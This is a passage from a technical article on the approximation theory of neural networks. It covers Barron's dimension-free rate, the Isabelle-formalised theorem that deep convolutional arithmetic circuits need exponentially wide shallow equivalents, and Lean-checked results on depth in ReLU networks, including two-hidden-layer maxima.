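A counting argument shows that large networks are unavoidable for Lipschitz functions as a class. With L/ε still 100 and d still 10, the cube can be divided into 50 cells per side, or 50¹⁰ cells in total. Each cell contains a pyramid of height ε that points up or down and is zero at the cell's edges. Every choice of directions gives a function with Lipschitz constant L. Any two choices differ by 2ε at the centre of some cell, so no network can be within ε of both.

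There are 2^(50¹⁰) choices, and each needs its own network. So for some of these functions, the weights must take up at least 50¹⁰ bits, or about 10¹⁷. At 32 bits per weight, that is about 3 × 10¹⁵ weights. This bound holds for any architecture, depth or activation function.

It limits bits, however, and not the number of weights. A real number has infinitely many digits, and a formula can hide a great deal of information in them. Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, give an extreme example with only three parameters:

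θ₁ cos(θ₂ cos(⌊θ₃x⌋)).

With suitable values of θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃, this can approximate any continuous function on [0, 1] as closely as we like. Mao and Xu therefore measure size in bits. For some deep ReLU networks, the error falls faster, relative to the number of weights, than classical methods allow. They argue that this advantage disappears when size is measured in bits.

Other lower bounds apply to methods that fix part of the approximation in advance. Baxter and Bartlett (2025), in *A result relating convex n-widths to covering numbers*, point out that if we choose n basis functions before seeing the target and adjust only their coefficients, the worst-case error typically falls no faster than n^(−1/d). With ten inputs, halving the error then takes 1,024 times as many basis functions. *Approximation Properties of Ridge Functions and Extreme Learning Machines* (2021) proves worst-case lower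 bounds for ridge functions with any finite set of directions fixed in advance, even when the shape of each ridge function is free. The example of g(x₁) + h(x₂) is a simple case of the same limitation.

### Barron's escape from the dimension

Andrew Barron found a large class of functions in 1993 for which the error falls at a rate that does not depend on d. The definition uses the Fourier transform, which writes a function as a blend of waves. In the version that Liao, Ming and Yu (2025), in *Sharp Uniform Approximation for Spectral Barron Functions by Deep Neural Networks*, use for the unit cube, the key quantity is

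v = ∫ |ξ|₁ |f̂(ξ)| dξ,

where |f̂(ξ)| is the strength of the wave with frequency vector ξ and |ξ|₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its components. The function may continue outside the cube in any way that makes v small. Barron's class contains the functions for which v is finite, so strong high-frequency waves are what it excludes.

The proof replaces the blend by a random sample:

1. **Write f as a blend of ridge functions.** Each wave is a cosine of 2πξ·x plus a constant phase, so it depends on a single weighted sum.
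2. **Turn the waves into steps.** Inside the cube, ξ·x covers an interval of length |ξ|₁, over which the cosine rises and falls by at most 2π|ξ|₁ in total. It is therefore a constant plus a blend of steps with total height at most 2π|ξ|₁. For f as a whole, the total height is at most C = 2πv.
3. **Draw m steps at random,** with probability proportional to their height, and average them with the right signs and scale. At each point x, the expected output is f(x) and the variance is at most C²/m.
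4. **Pick a good draw.** The mean squared error over the cube, averaged over all draws, is at most C²/m. At least one draw does no worse than this average.

The result is a network of m threshold units with a root-mean-square error of at most C/√m. If C = 1, 10,000 units are enough for an error of 0.01, whether there are ten inputs or a thousand. Steep sigmoids, or pairs of steep ReLU units, can replace the threshold units, and the average error this adds can be made arbitrarily small.

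This bounds only the average error, but there are also bounds on the uniform error. Liao and colleagues cite one for threshold units that is proportional to √d·v/√m, so the number of units needed for a given error and v grows only in proportion to d. They also weaken the condition on f by replacing |ξ|₁ with its square root in the definition. The average error then still falls like 1/√m, and the uniform error of ReLU networks grows only by a factor of about √(ln m).

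Networks cannot improve much on Barron's exponent of 1/2 for his class of functions. Mukherjee and Talukdar report that Yuly Makovoz raised it to 1/2 + 1/(2d) in 1996, with a matching lower bound, and this gain vanishes as the number of inputs d grows. Barron also proved that every method with fixed basis functions still suffers from the curse of dimensionality on this class. Networks avoid it because their directions can be chosen to suit the target function.

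### What the rate leaves in the constant

Researchers disagree about how far these results avoid the curse of dimensionality. Liao and colleagues write that networks can approximate these functions without suffering from it. *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) calls it "misleading" to suggest that theorems of this kind overcome the curse, since it may be hidden in the function classes themselves. It can also be hidden in a constant. One earlier bound in Liao and colleagues' comparison multiplies the rate 1/√m by 2ᵈ, so the number of units needed for a given error contains a factor of 4ᵈ, about a million for ten inputs. Later proofs removed that factor, but v can still grow with d.

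Mao and Xu's measure shows how small Barron's class is. With m bits, the best possible average error for functions of d inputs with r square-integrable derivatives is on the order of m^(−r/d). For Barron's class it is about m^(−1/2−1/d), up to a logarithmic factor. With ten inputs, the rate for Barron's class is m^(−0.6), the same as for functions with six derivatives, while the rate for functions with only one derivative is m^(−0.1). Halving the error takes about three times as many bits in Barron's class and 1,024 times as many for functions with one derivative.

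Mao and Xu conclude that dimension-free rates come from the choice of function class and not from the superiority of networks, and their comparison supports this. Barron's theorem is still useful when the target is known to have a small v. But in most machine learning applications, the target is known only through examples, so nobody can compute its Fourier transform.

The class also omits some functions that small networks can represent. A function with finite v must have a continuous slope, so the class excludes a single ReLU unit with its corner inside the cube, even though a network with one unit represents it exactly.

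No machine-checked proof of Barron's rate appears to exist. One looks well within reach, because the sampling proof needs only Fourier inversion and the variance of an average, both standard mathematics. TorchLean proves an explicit width for networks with one input, but its theorem for d inputs doesn't give a width. Bortolotto and colleagues proved a lower bound on the size of certain networks with many inputs, and Lean has checked it, but Barron's rate is an upper bound.

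## What did the Isabelle proof about deep and shallow networks establish?

The universal approximation theorems checked in Isabelle and Lean concern networks with one hidden layer, so they don't show any advantage to building deeper ones. An older Isabelle proof by Bentkamp and colleagues does compare depths. It formalises a theorem that Cohen, Sharir and Shashua (2015) proved on paper in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning*. For almost every choice of weights, a deep network of a certain kind computes a function that a shallow network must be exponentially larger to match. The significance of this result depends on the kind of network, what "almost every" means and what counts as a match.

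### Networks that multiply

A convolutional arithmetic circuit takes N input vectors x₁, …, x_N, each a list of M numbers. In image recognition, each vector might describe one patch of a picture. The circuit alternates two operations:

- A convolutional layer multiplies each vector by a matrix of weights, so every entry of the result is a weighted sum of the old entries.
- A pooling layer merges several vectors into one by multiplying them entry by entry. For example, (2, 3) and (5, 1) become (10, 3).

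There are no biases and no activation function. The products supply the nonlinearity that ReLU supplies in an ordinary network.

The deep circuit merges its vectors in pairs, so N vectors become N/2, then N/4, and finally one. This takes log₂ N pooling layers if N is a power of 2. The shallow circuit merges all N vectors in a single pooling layer. Both circuits then compute the output with one more set of weighted sums. Bentkamp and colleagues measure depth by the number of pooling layers, so the shallow circuit has depth 1 and the deep one has depth log₂ N. The width of a layer is the length of the vectors it produces.

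With four inputs and one output, a shallow circuit of width Z computes

y = Σ a_z (w_z,₁·x₁)(w_z,₂·x₂)(w_z,₃·x₃)(w_z,₄·x₄),

where z runs from 1 to Z. Each of the Z units forms one weighted sum of every input vector and multiplies the four results.

A deep circuit can compute (x₁·x₂)(x₃·x₄), the product of two dot products, with very few weights. Its first matrices leave the inputs unchanged, and the first pooling layer multiplies x₁ by x₂ and x₃ by x₄ entry by entry. The next matrices add up the entries of each result, and the second pooling layer multiplies the two sums. If the vectors have four entries each, expanding the expression gives 16 products, and a shallow circuit can use one unit for each. The proof's central example is a longer product of this kind.

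### The theorem and an example

Let r be the smaller of M and the width of the deep circuit's first layer. The fundamental theorem of network capacity states that no shallow circuit of width less than r^(N/2) computes the same function as the deep circuit, except when the deep circuit's weights lie in a null set, which has zero volume in the space of all deep weights.

Suppose there are 16 input vectors of length 4, every width in the deep circuit is 4, and there is one output. The first convolutional layer has 16 matrices with 16 weights each, the next three layers have 8, 4 and 2 such matrices, and the output needs 4 more weights. The total is 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 4 = 484 weights. For almost all settings of these weights, a shallow circuit needs at least 4⁸ = 65,536 units to compute the same function. Each unit has 4 weights for every input vector and one output weight, or 65 in all, so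 a shallow circuit of that size has about 4.26 million weights. With 32 input vectors, the deep circuit has 996 weights and the shallow one needs at least 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, units.

These widths are lower bounds. A shallow circuit with 4¹⁵ units, about 1.07 billion, can compute any function that the deep circuit with 16 inputs can. For typical weights, the number of units required is therefore between 65,536 and 4¹⁵, and the theorem does not narrow that range.

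Cohen and colleagues stressed the words "almost all" because most earlier results had shown only that some functions benefit from depth, and those functions might have been rare exceptions. They also showed that a deep circuit can copy any shallow one with only a polynomial increase in the number of weights. *Analysis and Design of Convolutional Networks via Hierarchical Tensor Decompositions* (2017) requires results for copying in both directions before it calls depth more efficient, and describes the advantage as "exponential and complete". The Isabelle theorem covers only the direction in which a shallow circuit copies a deep one and has to be large.

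Cohen and colleagues also proved a generalised theorem for intermediate depths. A circuit with d pooling layers needs a width of at least r^(N/2^d) just before its last pooling layer to match almost any deeper circuit, where r is now the smallest of M and the deeper circuit's first d widths. The exponent doubles with each pooling layer removed, so in the example the required width rises from 4 to 16 when one of the four layers is removed, to 256 when two are removed, and to 65,536 when three are removed.

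Isabelle has checked only the extreme case, which compares the deepest possible circuit with the shallowest. Bentkamp and colleagues chose this case because it contains all the essential ideas. Formalizing the general case would also require defining circuits of every depth and an operation that merges groups of indices. Bentkamp gave the general argument on paper in the thesis.

### What the formal statement says

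The current version of the proof is in Bentkamp (2025), in *Expressiveness of Deep Learning*, an entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs. In words, its main theorem reads:

for almost every assignment of real numbers to the deep circuit's weights, there are no width Z < r^(N/2) and no shallow weights for which the two circuits give the same output on every list of N real vectors of length M.

To check that the theorem makes the intended claim, a reader has to look at the definitions of circuits, their evaluation, and volume. The proof relies on a large library about tensors, but the theorem's statement does not mention tensors, so a badly chosen definition of a tensor could not change its meaning.

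The inputs in the formal theorem are arbitrary real vectors. Cohen and colleagues added a layer in front that applies M functions, such as Gaussians, to each patch of the image. They extended the result to such networks, provided that the M functions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Isabelle has not checked this extension.

The formal theorem also has a version for shared weights, in which all matrices in a layer are equal, as in ordinary convolutional networks. Bentkamp and colleagues left this version out of their conference paper and added it for the journal. With shared weights, the deep circuit in the example has only 68 weights. However, the Isabelle statement requires the shallow circuit to share its weights too, which makes the comparison too easy. A shallow circuit with shared weights processes every input in the same way, so swapping x₂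 and x₃ never changes its output. With four or more inputs and r at least 2, the swap does change the output of almost every deep circuit with shared weights, so no shallow circuit with shared weights can match it, whatever its width.

Cohen and colleagues proved the more interesting result, in which only the deep circuit shares its weights. This result follows quickly from other theorems in the Isabelle entry, because the key bounds on both circuits hold whether or not the weights are shared.

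### How the proof works

The argument reduces a question about functions to one about the rank of a matrix. The example with 16 inputs is large enough to show every step.

**From function to tensor.** If we fix all input vectors except one, the output of a circuit is linear in that one. The output is therefore a sum of terms

A(i₁, …, i₁₆) · x₁[i₁] · x₂[i₂] ⋯ x₁₆[i₁₆],

with one coefficient A(i₁, …, i₁₆) for each way of picking one entry from every input vector. An array of numbers with several indices is called a tensor, and this one has 4¹⁶ entries. Feeding the circuit vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere reads off the coefficients one at a time, so two circuits that compute the same function have the same tensor.

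We can rearrange the tensor of coefficients into a square matrix with 4⁸ = 65,536 rows. The odd-numbered indices i₁, i₃, …, i₁₅ determine the row, and the even-numbered ones determine the column. A single shallow unit multiplies together one weighted sum per input, so each of its coefficients is a product of 16 numbers, one for each index. Each entry in that unit's matrix is therefore a number that depends only on the row times a number that depends only on the column. This means the matrix has rank (the largest number of linearly independent rows) at most 1.

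The rank of a sum of matrices is at most the sum of their ranks. A shallow circuit with Z units therefore has a matrix of rank at most Z. If the deep circuit's matrix has rank R, every shallow circuit that computes the same function needs at least R units.

**One deep circuit with full rank.** The proof next exhibits deep weights for which the rank is as large as possible. With these weights, the circuit computes the product of eight dot products,

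(x₁·x₂)(x₃·x₄) ⋯ (x₁₅·x₁₆).

Its coefficient is 1 if i₁ = i₂, i₃ = i₄ and so on up to i₁₅ = i₁₆, and 0 otherwise. The coefficient is therefore 1 only when the row and column indices agree, so the matrix has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and its rank is 65,536. Multiplying out the eight brackets also gives 65,536 products, so the bound is exact for this function.

**From one circuit to almost all.** Let p(w) be the determinant of the deep circuit's matrix when its weights are w. The circuit only adds and multiplies, so every coefficient is a polynomial in the weights, and so is the determinant. It is not the zero polynomial, because it equals 1 at the weights just described. Wherever p(w) is not zero, the matrix has full rank and a shallow circuit needs at least 65,536 units. (If the first layer is narrower than the input vectors, p is the determinant of a suitable part of the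 matrix with r^(N/2) rows.)

The last step is to show that the zeros of a non-zero polynomial p have zero volume. If p has one variable, it has finitely many zeros. If it has several, we can treat it as a polynomial in the last variable whose coefficients are polynomials in the others. At least one coefficient is a non-zero polynomial, so by induction it vanishes only on a set of zero volume. Outside that set, fixing the other variables gives a line on which p has finitely many zeros. These zeros have zero length, and integrating over all the lines gives zero volume.

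### How formalisation changed the proof

Cohen and colleagues had proved the theorem with a single induction over the layers. They showed that, for almost all weights, the rank of the matrices squares at each pooling layer. In the example, it grows from 4 to 16, then to 256 and 65,536. The weighted sums between the pooling layers could lower the rank through cancellation, so at every step they also had to prove that this happens only on a null set of weights. Each step therefore combined tensors, matrices, polynomials and measure theory, the mathematics of volume.

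Bentkamp split the argument into separate parts before formalising it. One induction now shows that the coefficients are polynomials in the weights, and another computes the tensor of the one well-chosen circuit. The proof uses measure theory only once, at the end. The original argument also relied twice on a rule about the ranks of products that looked tedious to formalise. The restructuring removed one of these uses, and a simpler argument replaced the other.

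The reorganised proof gives a stronger result, because it places all exceptional weights inside the zero set of one explicit polynomial. A null set can be far more irregular. Bentkamp gives the example of all points whose first coordinate is a multiple of some small number ε. These points form parallel planes with no volume, yet every point in space lies within ε/2 of one. A polynomial's degree limits how densely such planes can be packed in its zero set. Bentkamp and colleagues report that Cohen's group later found the stronger result independently.

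The original proof takes about eight pages, and the Isabelle text about 2,000 lines. Another 5,000 lines went into general mathematics that the libraries lacked. Bentkamp and colleagues wrote a new library for tensors, added the rank to an existing matrix library, and proved the lemma on zero sets of polynomials. They also had to replace by hand more than 60 automatically found proof steps that depended on an external solver, because its behaviour might change between versions.

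A type in Isabelle/HOL cannot depend on a variable, but the number of rows in a matrix and the dimension of the weight space both vary with the size of the circuit. For matrices, Bentkamp and colleagues switched to a library with one type for all sizes. For volume in the weight space, they defined a new measure as the product of n copies of ordinary length, with n as a variable. They represented a tensor as a list of dimensions and a list of entries, where the length of the second list must equal the product of the numbers in the first.

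### Almost all weights

Cohen and colleagues explain null sets through probability. If we draw the deep weights at random from a continuous distribution, the probability of getting an exceptional setting is zero. This describes a circuit with random initial weights in exact arithmetic, not a trained circuit or one running on a real computer.

Training moves the weights in directions that depend on the data, and the final weights may lie in a set of zero volume every time. For example, a training program may remove connections that contribute little by setting their weights to exactly zero. If it switches off one of the four channels in the first layer of the example circuit, the remaining circuit has r = 3, and the theorem's bound drops from 65,536 units to 3⁸ = 6,561.

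A computer can store only finitely many different numbers, so it can represent only finitely many weight settings. Every finite set is a null set, so the null-set version of the theorem does not rule out that all the settings a computer can represent are exceptions.

Bentkamp and colleagues tried to close this gap with their polynomial. They used a bound that depends on the polynomial's degree to estimate the volume within a distance ε of its zero set, where ε is the precision of computer arithmetic. For a circuit with 65,536 inputs and widths of 100, they concluded that the bound is informative only if ε is below 2^(−170,000). No computer comes near such precision, so they suggested that the difference between deep and shallow circuits may be less dramatic in practice.

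That figure rests on a miscalculated degree. For a determinant with k rows, Bentkamp's thesis raises the degree of the matrix entries to the power k. But the determinant is a sum of products of k entries, so its degree is at most k times theirs. In the case the thesis considers, where the shallower circuit lacks only one layer, the degree is therefore at most about 1.3 billion, or 2³⁰, instead of 2^170,000. The same bound then becomes informative once ε is below about 2^(−63) of the range of the weights. For the comparison that Isabelle checked, the degree at this size is still about 2^217,700, so the bound remains useless.

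The Schwartz–Zippel lemma, a standard result in algebra, applies directly to finite grids. If p is a non-zero polynomial of degree D, and each variable independently takes one of q values with equal probability, then p is zero with probability at most D/q.

In the example with 16 inputs, each term of a coefficient contains one weight from each of the 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 31 matrices, so the determinant has degree 31 × 65,536 = 2,031,616. If every weight is a 32-bit fixed-point number, it can take about 4.3 billion values, and fewer than one in 2,000 weight settings are exceptions. With 16-bit weights, there are only 65,536 values and the bound D/q is 31, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

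A weaker claim about the width holds at lower precision. To rule out shallow circuits with fewer than k units, it is enough for some k × k submatrix to have a non-zero determinant, whose degree is only 31k. With k = 211, the lemma shows that at least 90% of the 16-bit weight settings need a shallow circuit with 211 units or more. For the large circuit with 65,536 inputs and 64-bit weights, taking k = 2⁴⁰ shows that more than 99% of the settings need over a trillion units. The polynomial version therefore implies much more about finite grids than Bentkamp and colleagues thought.

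This counting argument is not part of the machine-checked proof, because the Isabelle entry contains no bound on the polynomial's degree. The argument also assumes that the circuit adds and multiplies the stored weights without rounding. We can infer little about trained networks from the small fraction of exceptions, because training does not sample weights uniformly from the grid.

The Isabelle entry also proves a result that applies to a single trained circuit, without assuming that its weights are typical. If p(w) ≠ 0 for the circuit's weights w, no shallow circuit of width less than r^(N/2) computes the same function. In the example, a program could check this condition by showing that a matrix with 65,536 rows has a non-zero determinant. This takes roughly 10¹⁴ multiplications, which is feasible. The program can avoid rounding errors by scaling the weights to whole numbers and computing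 the determinant modulo a large prime. If the result is not zero, neither is the determinant. The calculation would prove only that a shallow circuit needs a width of at least r^(N/2) to compute the function, not that the function is right for its task.

### Exact equality and close approximation

The Isabelle theorem rules out only shallow circuits that match the deep one exactly on every input. It does not rule out a shallow circuit whose error is too small to matter, which would be good enough for a user.

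Even the step from "not equal" to "not arbitrarily close" can fail for sums of products. Take three vectors x, y and z with two entries each, and the function

f = x₂y₁z₁ + x₁y₂z₁ + x₁y₁z₂.

A shallow circuit needs three units to compute it exactly. But for a large number t, the two-unit expression

t(x₁ + x₂/t)(y₁ + y₂/t)(z₁ + z₂/t) − t·x₁y₁z₁

equals f plus terms that shrink like 1/t. Two units can therefore come as close to f as we like on any bounded region, with ever larger weights.

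This cannot happen to the deep circuits in the theorem, because the proof relies on the rank of a matrix, and a matrix of rank 65,536 is never the limit of matrices of lower rank. Cohen and colleagues used this to prove that, for almost all deep weights, the average squared error of any smaller shallow circuit stays above some positive number. That number depends on the weights, and they did not say how large it is. Bentkamp and colleagues did not formalise this part.

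We can calculate the error for particular circuits. If all entries of the input vectors are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the mean squared difference between the outputs of two circuits is the sum of the squared differences between their coefficients. The Eckart–Young theorem gives the smallest possible sum of squared differences between the entries of a given matrix and those of any matrix of rank at most Z.

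Depth is a large advantage when approximating the product of eight dot products. All directions in the function's matrix are equally important, so a shallow circuit with Z units has a relative error of at least √(1 − Z/65,536). With 32,768 units, half the full width, the error is at least about 71%, and reducing it to 10% takes at least 64,881 units.

The deep circuit's first layer can also give the four entries in each dot product the unequal weights 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The determinant is still non-zero with these weights, so an exact match still takes 65,536 units. But many of the 65,536 products have tiny coefficients, and a shallow circuit that keeps only the 4,964 products with the largest coefficients has an error of 10%. That circuit has about a thirteenth of the width in the theorem, though it is still far larger than the deep circuit.

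Other deep circuits are much easier to approximate. If all channels but one are switched off, the deep circuit computes a single product, and one shallow unit is enough. Small changes to the weights change the function only slightly, so one unit still approximates every deep circuit in a small region of positive volume around this setting. For any fixed tolerance, therefore, not almost all deep circuits need an exponentially large shallow one. The theorem holds for almost all weights only because it allows no error, or an error limit that depends on the weights and can be arbitrarily close to zero.

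### From circuits to ordinary networks

Bentkamp and colleagues acknowledge that convolutional arithmetic circuits are easy to analyse but little used in practice. Cohen and colleagues had hoped the circuits would be more useful in practice, since computing with logarithms turns them into SimNets, an architecture that had performed well on image recognition when computing power was limited.

The proof does not carry over to ReLU networks, because its first step needs an output that is linear in each input vector. Cohen and Shashua (2016), in *Convolutional Rectifier Networks as Generalized Tensor Decompositions*, adapted the tensor method to convolutional networks with ReLU and found that depth has a weaker advantage there. Bentkamp and colleagues report that, in these networks, the deep weight settings that a small shallow network can match exactly have positive volume. It is therefore no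 longer true that a small shallow network fails to match almost all deep weight settings exactly.

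## Do ReLU networks need depth?

Two results from 2026 concern depth in ReLU networks, and Lean has checked all of one proof and the core of the other. Bortolotto and colleagues found functions that a network with one hidden layer can approximate only if it has exponentially many units or enormous weights. Networks with two hidden layers need far fewer units. Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues proved in *Two ReLU Layers Is All You Need* that a network with two hidden layers can compute exactly any function that a deeper ReLU network computes. More than two hidden layers are never necessary, but they can make a network much smaller.

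### Earlier depth separations

In 2016, Matus Telgarsky counted the straight pieces that a network's graph can have along a line to show that shallower networks need exponentially more units for certain steep zigzag functions. Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir also proved a gap between networks with one hidden layer and networks with two that year, but they measured error with a probability distribution designed for the proof, whose density is the squared Fourier transform of a ball. Amit Daniely (2017) used a more natural distribution, pairs of points x and x′ drawn uniformly from a sphere. He showed that a network with one hidden layer needs exponentially many units for functions such as sin(πd³ x·x′) if its weights are at most exponentially large.

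Bortolotto and colleagues follow Daniely's strategy but use the most common distribution, in which the d inputs are independent and each is standard normal (Gaussian). Their targets are radial, meaning they depend only on the distance |x| from the origin.

### The target and the theorem

The main example is

F(x) = sin(4π√d |x|²), where |x|² = x₁² + … + x_d².

For d = 400, the function is sin(80π|x|²). A typical input lies at a distance of about 20 from the origin, and |x|² has mean 400 and standard deviation 28. The sine completes 40 cycles each time |x|² increases by 1, so it completes about 2,260 cycles within one standard deviation of the mean. Near distance 20, moving outwards by about 0.0003 takes the function from a peak to a trough.

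The theorem has two halves:

- **One hidden layer.** Suppose d is even and at least some threshold d₀. If a sum of r ridge functions, each with root-mean-square size at most M, approximates F with a mean squared error of at most c²/2, then r ≥ (c/4M)·2^(d/4).
- **Two hidden layers.** For every d and every ε with 0 < ε ≤ 1, some ReLU network has a root-mean-square error of at most ε and a width of at most C·d^(5/2)·(d + log(1/ε))/ε. Its weights and biases are at most C·(d + log(1/ε)).

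The lower bound covers all ridge functions, so it applies to any activation function, provided each unit's contribution has bounded size. If a ReLU unit's input weight vector, bias and output weight all have size at most B, its contribution has root-mean-square size at most √2·B². One hidden layer therefore needs a width of order 2^(d/4)/B². Under the same weight limit, the required width is exponential in d for one hidden layer and polynomial in d and 1/ε for two.

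### Why ridge functions miss a radial target

The proof of the lower bound uses Hermite polynomials, which begin 1, t, t² − 1, t³ − 3t. If t is a standard normal variable, the product of any two different Hermite polynomials averages to zero. For d independent standard normal inputs, products of these polynomials, one in each coordinate, have the same property. Every function with a finite mean square can be split into parts of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the mean squares of the parts add up to the mean square of the function. Degree here is like frequency in a Fourier series.

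Rotating the inputs changes neither F nor the Gaussian distribution. A ridge function g(v·x) therefore has the same correlation with F whatever its direction v, and we can replace it with its average over all directions without changing that correlation. The averaging removes almost all of the ridge function. For example, (v·x)² − 1 has a mean square of 2. Its average over all directions is |x|²/d − 1, which has a mean square of only 2/d. For a part of even degree n, the fraction of the mean square that survives is

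Kₙ = (1 · 3 · 5 ⋯ (n − 1)) / (d(d + 2) ⋯ (d + n − 2)).

Parts of odd degree vanish entirely.

The correlation between the degree-n parts of F and of a ridge function is therefore at most √Kₙ times the product of their root-mean-square sizes. Let A be the root-mean-square size of the part of F with degree d or higher. Without any ridge functions, the squared error on this part is A². Each ridge function can reduce that error by at most 2√K_d·A·M, so halving it takes at least A/(4M√K_d) ridge functions.

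Bortolotto and colleagues then use the estimate K_d ≤ 2^(−d/2) to get the factor 2^(d/4). This estimate is far from sharp, because when n = d the product simplifies to exactly 2^(1−d); for d = 4, it is 3/(4·6) = 1/8. The same argument therefore gives a factor of 2^((d−1)/2), almost the square of the published one. Lean has already checked the general bound with Kₙ left in the formula, so a formal proof of the stronger result would need little beyond a proof of this simplification.

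### Counting sign changes

The bound is useful only if A is not tiny. A measures how far F is from the best polynomial of degree below d. Because F is radial, the best polynomial is radial too, so it is a polynomial q in |x|² of degree below d/2.

When d = 400, as before, q has degree at most 199. About half of all inputs have |x|² between 380 and 420. Over this range the sine has 3,200 half-waves, alternately positive and negative. Since q has at most 199 zeros, at least 3,001 of the half-waves have no zero of q inside them. These form at most 200 runs of consecutive half-waves on which q keeps the same sign. The sine alternates within each run, so q has the opposite sign to the sine on about half of the run's half-waves, and on at least 1,400 in total. On each of those, the squared error is at least the square of the sine, which averages 1/2.

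The general proof repeats this count for every large d and shows that A is at least a constant c that doesn't depend on the number of inputs. For d = 400, combining the count with the exact distribution of |x|² gives A ≥ 0.30. By comparison, F has a root-mean-square size of about 0.71.

### The network with two hidden layers

The squared distance |x|² is a sum of d ridge functions, x₁² to x_d², so one hidden layer can approximate it well. The first hidden layer approximates each square with connected line segments, and adding these approximations gives a number s close to |x|². The second hidden layer approximates sin(4π√d s), a function of s alone, again with line segments.

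The sine's steepest slope is 4π√d, so an error in s can grow by up to that factor, and the first layer has to be accurate to about ε/(16π√d). The construction achieves this inside a ball of radius R, where R² = 2d ln 2 + 8 ln(4/ε). An input falls outside the ball with probability at most ε²/16. The second chain is flat beyond its end points, so the output always stays between −1 and 1, and these rare inputs add little to the average error.

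### What the theorem gives for 400 inputs

With d = 400 and ε = 0.2, R is about 24, and no weight or bias in the construction exceeds 580. Giving the network with one hidden layer the same limit, B = 580, leads to these sizes:

| Network | Units |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer, using K_d ≤ 2^(−d/2) | at least 2 × 10²³ |
| One hidden layer, using K_d = 2^(1−d) | at least 10⁵³ |
| Two hidden layers, as published | 7.4 trillion and 12 million |
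| Two hidden layers, with tighter error estimates | 14 million and 231,000 |

The published network is so large because its proof uses a weak bound on the error of the line segments. With n segments, the bound falls as 1/n, while the true error falls as 1/n². The last row uses the true error and lets neighbouring segments share units.

The figures in the table come from following the proof by hand for d = 400. None of them appears in the Lean theorem, which leaves three constants without numerical values. The theorem takes the threshold d₀ and the constant c from a version of Stirling's formula that holds only for "sufficiently large" d, and it asserts only that some C exists. The formal statement alone therefore does not establish whether 400 is above the threshold.

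### How much the conditions matter

This proof needs the limit on the weights because it directly bounds only the sum of the units' sizes. For d = 400, that sum must exceed 10²⁸, even with the weaker estimate of K_d. The theorem does not rule out a small network with very large weights, in which the units' contributions cancel almost completely to leave values between −1 and 1. Eldan and Shamir's lower bound, which uses a specially designed distribution, does not require a limit on the weights.

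The rapid oscillation is just as important. At distance 20 from the origin, the slope of F reaches about 10,000 when d = 400. If a target's sizeable parts all have degree at most some fixed n, the same argument gives a bound that grows only polynomially, like d^(n/4). The theorem shows that depth can matter enormously for one family of targets, but leaves open whether ordinary tasks contain such targets and whether training would find the good network.

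Measuring the error on average weakens the upper bound but not the lower bound. A network with a large average error also has a large maximum error, so the lower bound holds for both measures. The upper bound guarantees that the network with two hidden layers is within ε/2 of F everywhere in the ball of radius R, but outside the ball it guarantees only that the output lies between −1 and 1. No ReLU network could stay close to F everywhere, since F oscillates forever and the network has finitely many linear pieces.

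The restriction to even d is only for convenience. For odd d, the general theorem uses degree d − 1 instead.

### Exact representation and the maximum function

Every ReLU network computes a continuous, piecewise linear function. The input space splits into finitely many regions with flat boundaries, and on each region the function is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A ReLU network therefore can't compute a sine exactly. Conversely, for every continuous, piecewise linear function, some ReLU network computes it. The open question was how many hidden layers this takes if there is no limit on the width.

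In 2005 Shuning Wang and Xusheng Sun proved that every continuous piecewise linear function of d inputs can be written by adding and subtracting maxima of d + 1 affine functions (weighted sums of the inputs plus a constant). So if k hidden layers are enough to compute the maximum of any d + 1 numbers, they are enough to compute every such function.

A ReLU network needs one hidden layer to compute the maximum of two numbers, since max(x₁, x₂) = relu(x₁) − relu(−x₁) + relu(x₂ − x₁), and two hidden layers to compute the maximum of three. A single ReLU unit has a crease along an entire plane, where its slope changes by the same amount everywhere. In a sum of units, the creases on a given plane either add up to a constant change of slope or cancel everywhere. But max(x₁, x₂, x₃) has a crease on the plane x₁ = x₂ only where x₃ is smaller than both, so one hidden layer can't compute it. In *A Depth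 Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks*, Safran (2026) noticed that the original proof that three numbers need two hidden layers had overlooked the possible cancellation, and repaired the proof.

A ReLU network can compute the maximum of n numbers by repeatedly taking the maximum of pairs, which takes log₂ n hidden layers, rounded up. In 2021, Christoph Hertrich and three co-authors conjectured that no ReLU network can do it with fewer. Later papers confirmed this for networks with whole-number weights. But in 2025, Egor Bakaev and colleagues computed the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers, where the conjecture required three.

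In July, Rueß, Averkov and colleagues (2026) used a computer search to find two-hidden-layer networks that compute the maximum of ten numbers, and they extended this to twelve in a later version of their paper, *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*. They combined terms of the form max(P, Q), where P and Q are sums of pairwise maxima. The maximum does not depend on the order of its inputs, so they only had to check inputs sorted by size. For sorted inputs, each pairwise maximum is one of the inputs, so the search reduces to a finite system of linear equations that a computer can solve exactly. They conjectured that two hidden layers always suffice. Wang and Basu (2026), in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, independently found formulas for up to eight numbers. In August they still described it as "completely open" whether any fixed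 number of layers was enough.

By October, Brunck and colleagues had proved the conjecture that two layers are enough for any number of inputs. The older conjecture had already been disproved for five numbers, but this result shows that its error grows with the number of inputs, because the tournament needs more and more layers than the two that are sufficient.

### How two layers compute a maximum

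The proof translates functions into polytopes, which are solids with flat faces. A polytope P corresponds to the function whose value at x is the largest value of p·x over all points p in P. The maximum of n numbers corresponds to a simplex, which is a triangle for three numbers and a tetrahedron for four. One hidden layer can produce a parallelepiped (a slanted box), and a second can join the box to one more point to make a pyramid.

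If we cut a solid in two, its function equals the sum of the functions of the two pieces minus that of the cut. Brunck and colleagues start with a triangular prism, which a single cut divides into a tetrahedron and a pyramid with a parallelogram as its base. In formulas, this gives

max(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = max(x₂, x₃, x₄) + relu(x₁ − x₂) + max(x₁, x₃, x₄) − max(x₁, x₃ + relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₄ − x₃)).

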